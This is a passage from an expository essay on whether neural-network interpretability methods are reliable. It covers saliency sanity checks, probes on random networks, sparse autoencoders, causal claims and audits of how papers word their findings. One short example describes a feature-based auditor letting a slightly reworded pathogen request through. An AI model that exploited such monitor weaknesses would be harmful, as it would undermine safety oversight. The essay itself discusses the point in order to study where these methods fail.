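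For photographs they used Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, which they randomised in 17 stages. They also used smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and on little pictures of clothes. These were the main results:

| Method | How it makes a map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Finds how fast the class score changes with each pixel | Passed |
| GradCAM | Combines the patterns found by a late layer, weighted by their effect on the class score | Passed |
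| Guided Backprop | Works like the gradient, but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies a GradCAM map by a Guided Backprop map | Failed |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value | Mixed |
| Integrated gradients | Averages the gradients between a blank image and the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two images | Mixed |

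The researchers measured similarity in four ways. Two were rank correlations between the maps, one keeping the plus and minus signs and one ignoring them. The third was SSIM, a standard measure that compares two images window by window, and the fourth compared the directions of edges. To learn what a low score looked like, they compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with pure noise. The average score was within 0.002 of zero on every measure.

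Guided Backprop's maps hardly changed, no matter how much of the network the researchers randomized. In one example, the network estimated children's ages from X-rays of their bones. Its Guided Backprop map looked practically the same after the researchers randomized all its weights, so a radiologist who found the first map convincing should have found the second equally convincing.

The mixed results have a simple cause. Take four pixels with values 0, 0, 1 and 0.9, where the zeros are black background and the others are part of a digit:

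| | Background | Background | Digit | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Gradient, trained network | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Gradient × input | 0 | 0 | 3 | −1.8 |
| Gradient, random network | −3 | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| Gradient × input | 0 | 0 | −2 | 3.6 |

The signs have flipped, but in both maps the digit stands out against a blank background, because the background pixels are zero and so is anything multiplied by them. In the paper's bird photograph, people could still make out the bird after several stages of randomisation. The correlation that ignored signs stayed high, while the one that kept them fell to zero almost at once.

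Adebayo and colleagues compared the failed methods to an edge detector, a program that outlines sharp changes of brightness in a picture. An edge detector uses no network and no training data, yet its output looked very much like some of the saliency maps. They also worked out why a network can produce such a map. In a network with one layer of small filters, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the units around it are active. The same units are active throughout an even patch of sky, but this changes at the edge of a wing, so the map shows the wing's outline even if the filters are random.

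### Shuffling the labels

The second test randomises the data by shuffling the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7. The researchers trained a network until it got more than 95% of these labels right. Such a network has to memorise its examples, and it does no better than guessing on new pictures. A map that reflects how pictures relate to their labels should look different for this network than for one trained on the true labels.

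Gradient and GradCAM maps changed substantially. Guided Backprop's maps changed somewhat, but still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer. In the integrated gradients and gradient × input maps, the signs changed but the digit stayed clearly visible. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst might conceivably mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation, even though the network had learned nothing about digits in general.

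### Objections to the weight test

A map can also be the same for a trained and a random network because it is correct for both. When a picture shows just a digit on a black background, even a random network's output may depend mostly on the digit. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore designed tasks in which the outputs of trained and random networks should depend on different parts of the image. In one task, they placed two small photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the correct label. Guided Backprop highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for a random network. The plain gradient did the same, so both methods passed.

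This refutes the general claim that Guided Backprop ignores the model. But it doesn't help someone who has a Guided Backprop map of an ordinary photograph, because the earlier experiments show that the map would probably look the same if the network had never been trained. Yona and Greenfeld concluded instead that the test may be too easy to pass to help anyone choose between methods.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found problems with the scoring. One factor in SSIM, for two maps A and B, is

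(2 × covariance of A and B + C) / (variance of A + variance of B + C),

where C is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the whole factor is close to zero, which in this test is about the best possible score. Gradients in deep networks look a lot like noise. Some of their success may therefore come from being noisy, and the test can't tell how much.

Randomising from the output down also leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, and a correct map will leave the lake dark before and after the randomisation. Binder and colleagues therefore argue that a faithful method should produce somewhat similar maps before and after. In their own deletion test, which blurred the highlighted regions and measured the effect on the network's prediction, Guided Backprop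 did much better than the gradient. Deletion tests are also imperfect, so this conflicting result doesn't prove that the weight test ranked the methods wrongly.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. They randomised from the input upwards and averaged each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the picture. The gradient methods then looked worse, but the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.50 to 0.46 on one network and from 0.38 to 0.34 on another. Noise seems to account for only part of the original ranking. Their other repair avoids comparing maps. It measures the disorder (entropy) H of the values in a map and calculates

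(H for the random network − H for the trained network) / H for the trained network.

A positive result means the map became more disordered when the network lost what it had learned. None of the ten methods tested was consistently the best across several networks and datasets.

None of these critics disputes that an explanation should depend on the model, but passing a test of that dependence doesn't prove the explanation is correct. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the weight test on a new kind of image classifier, found that the maps changed a lot, and inferred that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". But a program that used the network's weights to seed a random-number generator, and then drew dots at the positions it generated, would also pass.

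### Changes that should make no difference

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested the opposite requirement, that a map should stay the same if the network's behaviour does. The linear loan model makes the idea easy to follow. Suppose the bank starts to record debt as the number of tenths of income above 30%, and lowers the model's constant from 3 to 0 to compensate. Every applicant keeps the same score. Gradient × input gives the refused applicant these two charts:

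| | Debt counted from zero | Debt counted from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3 | 0 |
| Account age | +2 | +2 |
| Late payments | −2 | −2 |
| Debt | −4 | −1 |
| **Score** | **−1** | **−1** |

Debt has gone from the main reason for the refusal to the smallest one only because the bank changed how it writes down a number. Debt does lose her only one point compared with somebody who owes 30%, but the second chart has to state that comparison.

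Kindermans and colleagues compared two networks that read handwritten digits. The first took pixel values from 0 to 1. The second took the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, and they adjusted the constants in its first layer so that both networks gave identical outputs. The gradient and Guided Backprop produced the same maps for both networks, but gradient × input did not. Integrated gradients produced the same maps when its starting point was a black image, because the value of black shifted from 0 to −1 along with the other pixel values, but it produced different maps when the starting point was an image of zeros.

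They then replaced the uniform shift with one they had calculated from a drawing of a cat. The handwritten digit was still visible and the network's predictions were unchanged, but several methods, including integrated gradients with the black starting point, now displayed a cat as the explanation. A person would notice the cat, but the researchers point out that it is much less clear how anyone would notice the same manipulation in an audio recording.

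When tested on handwritten digits, Guided Backprop passed the shift test but failed the weight test. A researcher who had run only the shift test could have reported it as reliable.

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) altered images so slightly that people couldn't see the difference and the network gave the same label, yet the saliency map could highlight a different part of the picture. Both maps can still be correct, just as the small loan network had different derivatives for two nearly identical applicants and both sets were correct. But a map of one picture may not hold for a nearly identical one, and somebody who controls the picture can influence the explanation without changing the decision, which matters if the explanation is for an auditor.

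### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis, which ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number, found spots in the salmon's brain that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) does something similar with BERT, a language model that turns text into lists of numbers, layer by layer. The paper gives 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews to an untrained BERT with random weights. It averages each layer's activity over the sentence, finds the main directions in which this activity varies, and checks whether each direction correlates with the sentence being positive or negative. A number of them do, at the usual 5% significance level.

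Suppose a researcher runs 600 independent tests of this kind and there is nothing to find. Each has a 5% chance of a false positive, so the researcher should expect

600 × 0.05 = 30 false positives.

The chance of getting none is 0.95⁶⁰⁰, or about 4 in 100 trillion. A paper that showed the best five of these results could look very convincing.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.05 / 600, or about 0.00008, and the chance of even one false positive falls to just under 5%. But with 300 sentences, the correlation needed to pass rises from about 0.11 for a single test at the 5% level to about 0.23 after the correction, so the researcher will miss many relationships that are real but weak.

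The paper deliberately left out the correction to show what happens without it, and calls this the easy case. A harder one involves probes, simple classifiers trained to read some property from a network's internal activity. A probe on the random BERT also predicted sentiment better than guessing. This needn't be a fluke. Random weights scramble the words of a review but don't erase them, so "superb" still produces different activity from "dull", and the probe can learn from the labels which is which. A probe can therefore find information about sentiment in a network that hasn't learned anything about it.

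*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four kinds of failure:

- Estimation error: another sample or random seed would give a different result, or nobody corrected for the number of tests.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits badly, as when someone describes the loan network with a single weighted sum.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
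- Mismatch between measurement and claim: the researcher shows that a probe can read sentiment, and claims that the network computes it.

The BERT demonstration combines the first and the last. The paper considers non-identifiability the deepest problem, because better statistics don't remove it.

### Comparing a probe with random networks

The paper proposes a test for the mismatch. A researcher runs the same method on B networks with the same design and random weights, counts how many score at least as well as the trained network, and calculates

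p = (1 + that number) / (B + 1).

In a hypothetical example, a probe predicts sentiment from a trained network with 80% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. On 20 random networks, it averages 72%, with a maximum of 77%. The probe beats guessing by 30 points on the trained network, but it also beats guessing by an average of 22 points on the random ones, so only 8 points can be attributed to what the network learned. None of the random networks reached 80%, so p = 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. If two of them had reached it, p would be 3/21, or about 0.14.

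With 20 random networks, p can never be lower than about 0.048. If the researcher tests all 12 layers of a network and corrects for multiple tests, each layer needs a p of 0.05 / 12, or about 0.004, which requires at least 239 random networks.

The paper applied the test to three real cases with 100 random networks each:

| What the probe reads | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with random networks |
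|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, in BERT | Every layer far better | No layer distinguishable |
| Parts of speech, in BERT | Accuracy highest in the middle layers | Only the middle layers better, and by much less |
| Location of places, in a small language model called Pythia | Far better from the start | Final layers clearly better |

The sentiment result shows that this probe's accuracy isn't good evidence that BERT has learned anything about sentiment, though it may still have learned something.

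The third case concerns the well-known finding that language models contain something like a map of the world, based on a probe that can read a place's latitude and longitude from the model's activity when it processes the name. In Pythia, the probe could already explain about 45% of the variation in location from the word embeddings, before the first layer. With random layers, this fell to about 38% by the end. The trained layers do contribute something, since they outperformed the random ones by about 25 standard deviations in the final layers.

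The random networks in this test kept Pythia's trained embeddings, which already contain a good deal of geographic information, so the comparison shows only how much the trained layers add. The trained model's advantage would presumably have been larger if the paper had randomised the embeddings too. The meaning of the result depends on the choice of control, and the paper asks researchers to report which one they used.

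Other controls, such as shuffling the labels or rotating the network's activity in a random direction, take less compute and need no retraining. The paper exempts studies of what people understand and exploratory work, which is supposed to produce hypotheses. Researchers who judge methods by their usefulness are still not exempt, because a method can score well on a benchmark of practical tasks even if it would do just as well on a random network.

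### Readable features in random transformers

Sparse autoencoders, which Google DeepMind's team had spent much of 2024 on, are open to the same mistake. A sparse autoencoder takes a network's activity at one point, a list of N numbers, and passes it through a layer of M units, where M is larger than N. From those units it tries to rebuild the original list. Training typically minimises

reconstruction error + λ × (total activity of the units),

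so the autoencoder has to get the list right while using as little activity as possible. In practice, only a few units are active at a time.

In a toy version with N = 2 and M = 3, the units stand for the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activity (3, 4) can be rebuilt as 3 of the first plus 4 of the second, for a total of 7, or as 5 of the third alone. The penalty favours the third. Researchers then collect the texts that activate this unit most strongly, look for what they have in common, and name the unit. Named units are called features.

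*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites Heap and colleagues (2025), who found that sparse autoencoders also produce seemingly interpretable features in transformers (the type of network behind current language models) with random weights. The reason may be the same as with the random BERT. Each word enters the network as its own pattern of numbers, so an autoencoder could find a feature that responds to "Tuesday" even if the network is untrained.

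A list of readable features is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned the concepts the features are named after. The evidence is stronger if changing a feature changes the model's behaviour in the way you would expect from its name. For example, when researchers boosted features related to regular expressions, a notation for searching text, the model got better at programming tasks that needed regular expressions.

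### Three standards for four families of methods

That example comes from Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. They would like to use interpretability to evaluate models, in addition to scores on benchmarks, and think this requires claims that meet three standards. Some test must be able to prove a claim wrong. Researchers must find the same mechanism again in new runs and on somewhat different data. And the claim must predict what the model will do in conditions nobody has tried yet. This is how they rate four families of methods:

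| Methods | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models first predict concepts that experts have defined, such as signs of arthritis in a knee X-ray, and then base their answer on those concepts. The models are easy to test because a doctor who disagrees about a concept can correct it and see whether the answer improves. However, the concepts rarely carry over to another task.

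Sparse autoencoder features are hard to reproduce because they depend on the text used to train the autoencoder. For example, researchers used a model's activity in chats to identify a feature for refusing requests, but the feature no longer worked when they gave the same model ordinary web text.

The ratings are judgements, and some are debatable. Attention gets a "no" for falsifiability, yet Jain and Wallace stated a claim about attention precisely enough to test it, and the results counted against it. Falsifiability is a property of claims rather than methods, so a careful researcher can make a falsifiable claim with almost any method. The "yes" for probing also needs qualifying, because a probe may give the same answer every time yet give nearly the same answer on a random network.

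Lee and colleagues think methods that intervene on a network come closer to what Leavitt and Morcos wanted, but often still fall short. The same intervention may work on one input but not on a similar one, or may affect several behaviours at once.

They also describe a case that a control test couldn't settle. In it, a system that translates English into Spanish is trained on texts in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One neuron makes it choose the masculine word for "the". The neuron might respond to doctors, which would be a bias, or to men, which would be correct in Spanish. Switching it off changes the translation, and a network with random weights would be unlikely to have a neuron that works this way, so both descriptions pass. The two descriptions make different predictions only for sentences about a female doctor or a man with another job, which the training texts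 don't contain.

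## What evidence from inside a network can establish

Switching off the translation neuron changes the Spanish, so the system does use it. Whether it is a neuron for doctors or a neuron for men is another matter, and no number of sentences like those in the training texts will settle it. Suppose the neuron follows this rule:

activity = d × doctor + m × man

Suppose a researcher models a neuron's activity as d × doctor + m × man, where "doctor" is 1 if a sentence is about a doctor and 0 if it isn't, and "man" is 1 if the sentence is about a man and 0 if it isn't. In the training texts, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so the two values are always equal. If the activity is 1 for male doctors and 0 for everybody else in these texts, the researcher can conclude only that d + m = 1. The neuron could respond only to doctors (d = 1, m = 0), only to men (d = 0, m = 1), or equally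 to both (d = m = 0.5). A sentence about a female doctor would reveal d, and one about a male nurse would reveal m. If the activity were 0 for both sentences, the formula would be wrong, and the neuron would respond only to the combination of doctor and man.

This is a problem of identifiability. Evidence identifies an answer if it fits only that answer, or only one defined set of equivalent answers. The training texts identify the sum d + m but not d, so the researcher can predict the neuron's activity for male doctors but not for female doctors.

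Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them or picking them up won't show which one is magnetised, but a magnet will. In another of their examples, which could easily happen by accident, the honest texts a researcher collects are also the more formal ones, so a feature that responds to formality passes every test for honesty.

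### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three rungs of a ladder, and Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to interpretability. Their running example is a chatbot that refuses some harmful requests:

| Rung | Question | Typical experiment | What a "yes" leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Does activity in this layer predict refusal? | Train a probe | Whether the model uses that activity |
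| Intervention | Does changing the activity change how often the model refuses? | Remove a part, or add a direction to the activity | Whether other parts can do the same job, and whether the result holds for new prompts |
| Counterfactual | The model answered this prompt. Would it have refused if the activity had been different? | Work out what would have happened in this one case | Whether the same is true of any other prompt |

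Evidence from one rung doesn't support a claim on a higher one. A correlation, on the first rung, doesn't establish a cause, on the second. It is easier to miss that an average effect, on the second rung, doesn't establish what would have happened in a particular case, on the third. Suppose a change to the activity raises refusals from 40 to 70 out of 100 harmful prompts. The model may now refuse 30 of the 60 prompts it used to answer, with nothing else changed. Or it may refuse all 60 and answer 30 of the 40 it used to refuse. The average effect is the same, but the chance that the change would have stopped a particular harmful answer is 50% in the first case and 100% in the second.

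This gap should be smaller for networks than in medicine, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one piece of activity altered, while a doctor can't go back and treat the same patient differently. Joshi and colleagues think these reruns usually fall short of the third rung, because someone still has to specify what stays fixed while the activity changes. That seems too strict for a question about a particular set of numbers in layer 5, which a rerun answers directly. It is right for the questions people care about, such as whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful. The researcher can't answer that without knowing which activity is the recognition, which is the same problem as with the doctors and the men.

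### When either of two parts is enough

Interventions can also mislead about the causal questions they are meant to answer. Suppose a network produces an output if either part A or part B is active, and both are active. A researcher who removes only A sees no change and may conclude that A has no role. Removing only B also changes nothing, and the output disappears only when the researcher removes both.

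Kevin Wang and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". They found attention heads (components that move information between words) that copy the name "Mary" to the end. When they switched those heads off, other heads that had contributed little began copying the name instead.

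A researcher can also run the experiment in the opposite direction, by starting with a run in which neither part is active and copying in A's activity from another run. This technique is called activation patching. Together, the two experiments separate three cases:

| How the network works | Remove A when both are active | Add A when neither is active |
|---|---|---|
| Output needs A or B | No change | Output appears |
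| Output needs A and B | Output disappears | No change |
| A plays no part | No change | No change |

Joshi and colleagues endorse testing a component both by removing it and by adding it, an approach they credit to earlier guidance on patching. The two tests together can still miss a component that matters. If the output needs either C or the combination of A and B, removing A changes nothing because C is enough, and adding A changes nothing because B is missing, so A appears to do nothing.

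Researchers could test removing parts in combination, but there are many combinations. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which gives 10,296 pairs and about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations of all sizes. Finding an effect is therefore good evidence that a part matters under the conditions tested, but finding no effect is weak evidence that it doesn't.

### "Mechanistic", "feature" and "circuit"

Mechanistic interpretability, the research that explains a network by the computations inside it, might seem safe from the complaint that Lipton made about "interpretable" in 2016. A mechanism is how causes produce effects, which is a fairly definite thing to claim. But Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found four uses of the word in interpretability research:

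- a narrow technical one, for work that makes a causal claim
- a broad technical one, for any exploration of a model's internals
- a narrow cultural one, for the work of a particular movement
- a broad cultural one, for the whole field of interpretability

A probe that reads sentiment from a model's activity is mechanistic in the second sense and not in the first.

Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the confusion to two communities that developed in parallel. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, language researchers produced many probing results between 2016 and 2019. Researchers working mostly on images were arguing in the online journal *Distill* that networks contain features people can understand, and in 2020 they began a programme called "Circuits", which treated a network as features connected by understandable algorithms. The programme later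 moved on to language models, and this kind of work became known as "mechanistic interpretability". The older language community has since adopted the name too. The name now partly identifies who did the research, which doesn't help a reader who wants to know what the research established.

"Feature" also has several meanings. Joshi and colleagues list four things that mechanistic researchers call a feature: a single neuron, a direction in the network's activity, a unit of a sparse autoencoder, and a node in a circuit. In the neighbouring field of causal representation learning, a feature is a real-world factor that helped produce the data. The choice of definition affects even simple counts. In the toy example of a sparse autoencoder, the activity (3, 4) counts as two features if a feature is a neuron, but as one if it is a unit of the autoencoder. The autoencoder represents this activity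 with one unit only because of the penalty in its training, so the single unit is not evidence that the network itself uses the two neurons as a pair.

People usually describe a circuit as the smallest part of a network that drives some behaviour. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) leaves "smallest" out of its formal definition because finding the smallest circuit is computationally intractable. Under that definition, the whole network counts as a circuit. When a paper refers to "the circuit" for a task, the phrase may mean the only circuit or just the one that was found.

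### Rating the wording of 186 claims

Joshi and colleagues tried to measure how often the wording of papers goes beyond their experiments. They collected 186 claims from 50 papers on the insides of models. Under human oversight, the language model Claude Opus 4.5 rated each claim's method and wording separately on Pearl's ladder. Phrases like "is decodable from" counted as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" as counterfactual, the top rung. A claim was potentially overstated if its wording ranked higher than its method.

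By this measure, 99 of the 185 claims with valid scores (53.5%) were overstated. Most were one rung too high, typically because they described what a part "performs" or "encodes" based on a patching experiment. The rate was 53% both inside and outside abstracts, so pressure to be brief doesn't explain the overstatement.

The number is less certain than its decimal place suggests. When seven language models rated all the claims again with the same instructions, the share they judged overstated ranged from 34% to 66%. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the seven, found 42% when rating the claims a second time. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and had set a target beforehand of more than 0.6. The raters reached 0.66 on the methods but only 0.56 on the wording, and all seven agreed about the wording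 of just 34% of the claims. They may also share biases, because they were all trained on much the same papers.

Some of the coding rules raise the share of claims counted as overstated. A claim that a layer "may encode" sentiment is treated the same as a claim that it "encodes" sentiment. When the researchers stopped counting 12 claims that were overstated only because of a conventional verb or the word "the", the share fell to 47%.

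The word "encodes" poses a more awkward problem because the paper places it at both ends of its scale. The raters' instructions put it on the top rung, so anyone who trains a probe and writes that the model encodes sentiment is two rungs too high. The paper's closing checklist, meant to help authors match their claims to their evidence, puts "X encodes Y" on the bottom rung, where the same sentence would be fine. If the scale's designers are inconsistent about the word, ordinary readers will surely disagree about it too. This supports their complaint about the vocabulary better than it supports the 53.5% figure.

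Joshi and colleagues warn against treating the result as evidence that the findings themselves are unreliable. In one of their cases, a paper claimed to have fully reverse-engineered the algorithm a network had learned. The method did not support a claim that strong, but several groups have since replicated the paper's findings. Their study measures the risk that readers will conclude more than the experiments showed.

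### Looking for the assumptions

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) want anyone who makes causal claims about a network to state the assumptions under which the evidence supports them, so that others can challenge those assumptions. Economists have to do this when they claim, for example, that a training scheme raised wages.

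Activation patching relies on at least three assumptions: the circuit includes all the paths that matter, copying in the activity doesn't activate a normally dormant path, and the score measures the behaviour in question. A large effect doesn't test the second assumption (in Lin and Liu's summary, "Validation is not identification"), because the effect could have travelled through the dormant path.

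Some problems with evidence from inside a network surfaced only later. In 2024 Makelov and colleagues changed a network's activity along a direction that seemed to carry some feature, and the behaviour changed as expected. But activating a different direction, at right angles to the first, had the same effect, so the experiment hadn't shown which one the network relied on. In 2025 Leask and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders of different sizes on the same model. About a third of the features in a larger one were missing from a smaller one, and many of the larger one's features were combinations of others. These results are hard to reconcile with earlier papers' unstated assumption that sparse autoencoders find the model's own basic units.

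Lin and Liu checked ten well-known papers from four lines of research:

| What they looked for | Result in ten papers |
|---|---|
| A section devoted to identification assumptions | None |
| Some discussion of assumptions | 6 |
| A test that could refute the causal claim | None, though 3 partly examined how sensitive their conclusions were |
| A score offered as causal support without stated assumptions | 5 clearly, 3 partly |

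The two papers that kept scores and assumptions apart were both about how such methods fail. One person did the coding, and Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so the results aren't estimates for the whole field. Lin and Liu can also be a little harsh on individual papers. They criticize Wang and colleagues for never engaging with the possibility of parallel paths, but Wang and colleagues themselves reported the backup heads.

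The second audit used two coders and covered 30 papers, and again found none with a dedicated section on assumptions. This is much weaker evidence than the first audit because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. An abstract would hardly ever reveal that a paper has such a section, so a count of zero was almost guaranteed.

The other counts depend heavily on the coding rules. The number of papers that offered a score in place of assumptions was 19 if disagreements between coders were resolved in the papers' favour and 26 if they were resolved against them. The coders agreed 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, which gives a Cohen's kappa of only 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Lin and Liu take the disagreement as a sign that papers don't state their assumptions clearly enough for anyone to recognise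 them. That may be so, but unclear coding rules would produce the same disagreement, as would judging a paper's assumptions from its abstract.

The conclusion therefore rests mainly on the first audit, which shows that some of the field's most influential papers made causal claims without stating what those claims depended on. How common this is remains unknown.

### When do two networks work the same way?

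Even if a paper lists its assumptions, it still has to be clear what would make an interpretation correct. Sun and Toneva start with a task that can be solved in more than one way. A network has to say whether a list of three numbers contains 1, 2 and 3 exactly once each, so [3, 1, 2] is a yes and [1, 2, 2] is a no. It could sort the list and compare the result with [1, 2, 3], or it could look for duplicates. Both procedures always give the right answer, so testing a perfect network from the outside cannot reveal which one it uses.

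Their proposal is that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This allows someone to ask whether two networks work the same way without first saying what that way is. The test goes roughly like this:

1. Make a variant of each network by altering parts that don't matter for the task.
2. Check whether the first network's internal activity is closer to that of its own variant than to that of the second network. A linear transformation may line them up first.
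3. Do the same for the second network, and repeat for n rounds.
4. Calculate 1 − |wins/n − 1|, where a win means that a network was closer to its own variant.

If two networks work the same way, each should win, meaning it is closer to its own variant, about half the time. Over 100 rounds, or 200 comparisons, 104 wins would give a score of 0.96. If the networks work differently, each will nearly always win, and 190 wins would give a score of 0.10.

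Sun and Toneva tested this on lists of ten numbers. They wrote six procedures by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same procedure scored high. Pairs with different sorting procedures averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting network and a counting network averaged 0.01, so the score also reflected how different the procedures were.

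They also applied it to the task with John and Mary. GPT-2 models resembled one another, as did models in the Pythia family (the averages were 0.73 and 0.92), but the average across the two families was only 0.13. This matches what other researchers had found by tracing circuits. A small model that could stand in for a large one would be useful because it is much easier to study.

The first step, altering only the parts that don't matter, requires knowing which parts do. For GPT-2 and Pythia, that knowledge came from the earlier circuit studies. If those studies missed a backup head, the test will treat it as a part that doesn't matter. The definition also needs a fixed level of detail, because at the coarsest level, where the whole network is a single component, any two networks with the same outputs have the same interpretation.

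### Explanations that can rebuild the parts

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) defines a valid interpretation of one network instead of comparing two. It uses category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures fit together. Its main requirement is that two explanations of a part agree, one based on the part's place in the network and the other on what the part does. An interpretation fails if it labels a part without checking the part's behaviour, or if it describes behaviour without saying which parts produce it.

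They add a test of faithfulness. From the explanation of each part, it must be possible to rebuild what the part does, within some chosen margin of error. Take the small loan network, in which

unit 1 = max(0, late payments + debt − 4).

The explanation "late payments plus tenths of income in debt, above a total of 4" is precise enough that anyone could rebuild the unit from it. "A measure of financial trouble" is too vague for that, since it could describe thousands of different units. "A mathematical function" is true of the unit but useless as an explanation.

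Gauderis and colleagues prefer the shortest of the faithful explanations. They add the lengths of the wiring diagram, the descriptions of the parts, and the explanation relating those parts to ideas people already have. Suppose that splitting one complicated part into five simple but odd ones saves 300 bits of description. The split is worthwhile only if explaining the odd parts takes fewer than 300 extra bits.

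A computer can calculate the first two lengths. The third depends on the reader, and Gauderis and colleagues don't offer a way to measure it. They suggest choosing a measure of length that favours descriptions one expects people to find easy, and they prove that if the measure ranks descriptions in the same order as people find them difficult, then shorter will always be better overall. That condition is the hardest part to establish, and the paper reports no experiments that test it, so Doshi-Velez and Kim would call the measure an unvalidated proxy.

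These definitions specify more exactly what a correct interpretation requires, but researchers still have to choose how detailed it should be, how much error to allow and who it is for.

### How far can a stand-in drift from the model?

Many interpretations describe the model only indirectly. The researcher trains a more readable network to imitate one part of the model, then interprets the imitation. Such imitations include sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which copy one layer's computation. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) ask how badly such an imitation can go wrong when somebody rewords the input.

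In one example, an auditor reads a network's features to decide whether to block a request about cultivating a pathogen. After the request is reworded slightly, the strongest features are about workplace culture, and the auditor lets it through.

They measured this on five families of models by comparing the 20 strongest features before and after a change to the text. The score was the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either list, so if 10 of the 20 stay the same, the score is 10/30, or 0.33. For the sparse autoencoder on GPT-2, replacing a single word with a synonym lowered the score to 0.27 in the worst layer, meaning only eight or nine of the 20 features remained. Rewriting the whole sentence lowered it to 0.05, or about two of the 20. Features changed less in other autoencoders. The one on Google's Gemma 2 kept about 15 of its 20 features after a single synonym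 replacement.

Changed features don't prove that the imitation is wrong, since the model's own computation may have changed too. GPT-2's next-word prediction changed in 21% of cases when one word was replaced with a synonym. Ladner and Althoff therefore measured the gap between the imitation and the part of the model it imitates. They built a region around each sentence to cover the possible synonyms, and used formal verification methods to prove an upper limit on the gap within that region. Then they searched for inputs that produced a large gap. The largest possible gap must lie between the largest one they found and the proven limit.

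In GPT-2, both numbers rose in later layers. The rise in the second means that the imitations get worse, not just that the proofs get looser. Ladner and Althoff think the later layers are arguably too inaccurate for meaningful interpretation.

The paper's main results concern existing imitations of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and check one layer at a time, so they don't prove that mechanistic interpretability must fail, despite the title. The paper also reports a partial remedy, which is to retrain the sparse autoencoder at layer 6 to keep the worst-case gap small. This lowered the proven limit on the gap by about 90%, and the autoencoder used 81% fewer features at a time. Even then, only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to survive a rewording, possibly because GPT-2 itself is so sensitive to changes in its input.

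Two sparse autoencoders could both reproduce a network's activity exactly but break it into different features. Exact reproduction therefore would not settle whether the features are identifiable, meaning that the activity determines them uniquely.

### Tests where somebody knows the answer

One solution is to test a method on a network whose workings are already known. If a researcher writes a network by hand so that its output needs A or B, then A plays a part, and a method that reports otherwise is wrong. In a trained network, the same report could be correct. Sun and Toneva's lists of numbers are a test of this kind. Such tests are very good at exposing methods that fail, but less good at showing that a method will succeed on a trained model, because a trained model may spread a computation over many parts in ways that nobody would write by hand.

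Another option is a shared benchmark, where every method is tested on the same models and tasks. The best known is MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Aaron Mueller and colleagues released in 2025. Half of it compares methods for finding the circuit behind a task, and the other half compares methods for finding where a model stores a quantity the task requires. In the second half, a method that learned from labelled examples did best, and the features of sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons. This would have been hard to learn from separate papers that each used their own task and score.

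A shared benchmark can show which of two methods does better on a given measure, but not whether the measure identifies the right answer. If the score is the effect of an intervention, two different circuits with the same effect get the same score. Similarly, Lin and Liu note that when a method searches for a match between a network and a proposed algorithm, a high score may mean that the search was flexible enough to find a match that isn't really there. Sun and Toneva cite a proof that, under mild assumptions, a search with no restrictions on the kind of match can fit almost any algorithm to almost any network.

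### Does exploratory work have to meet this standard?

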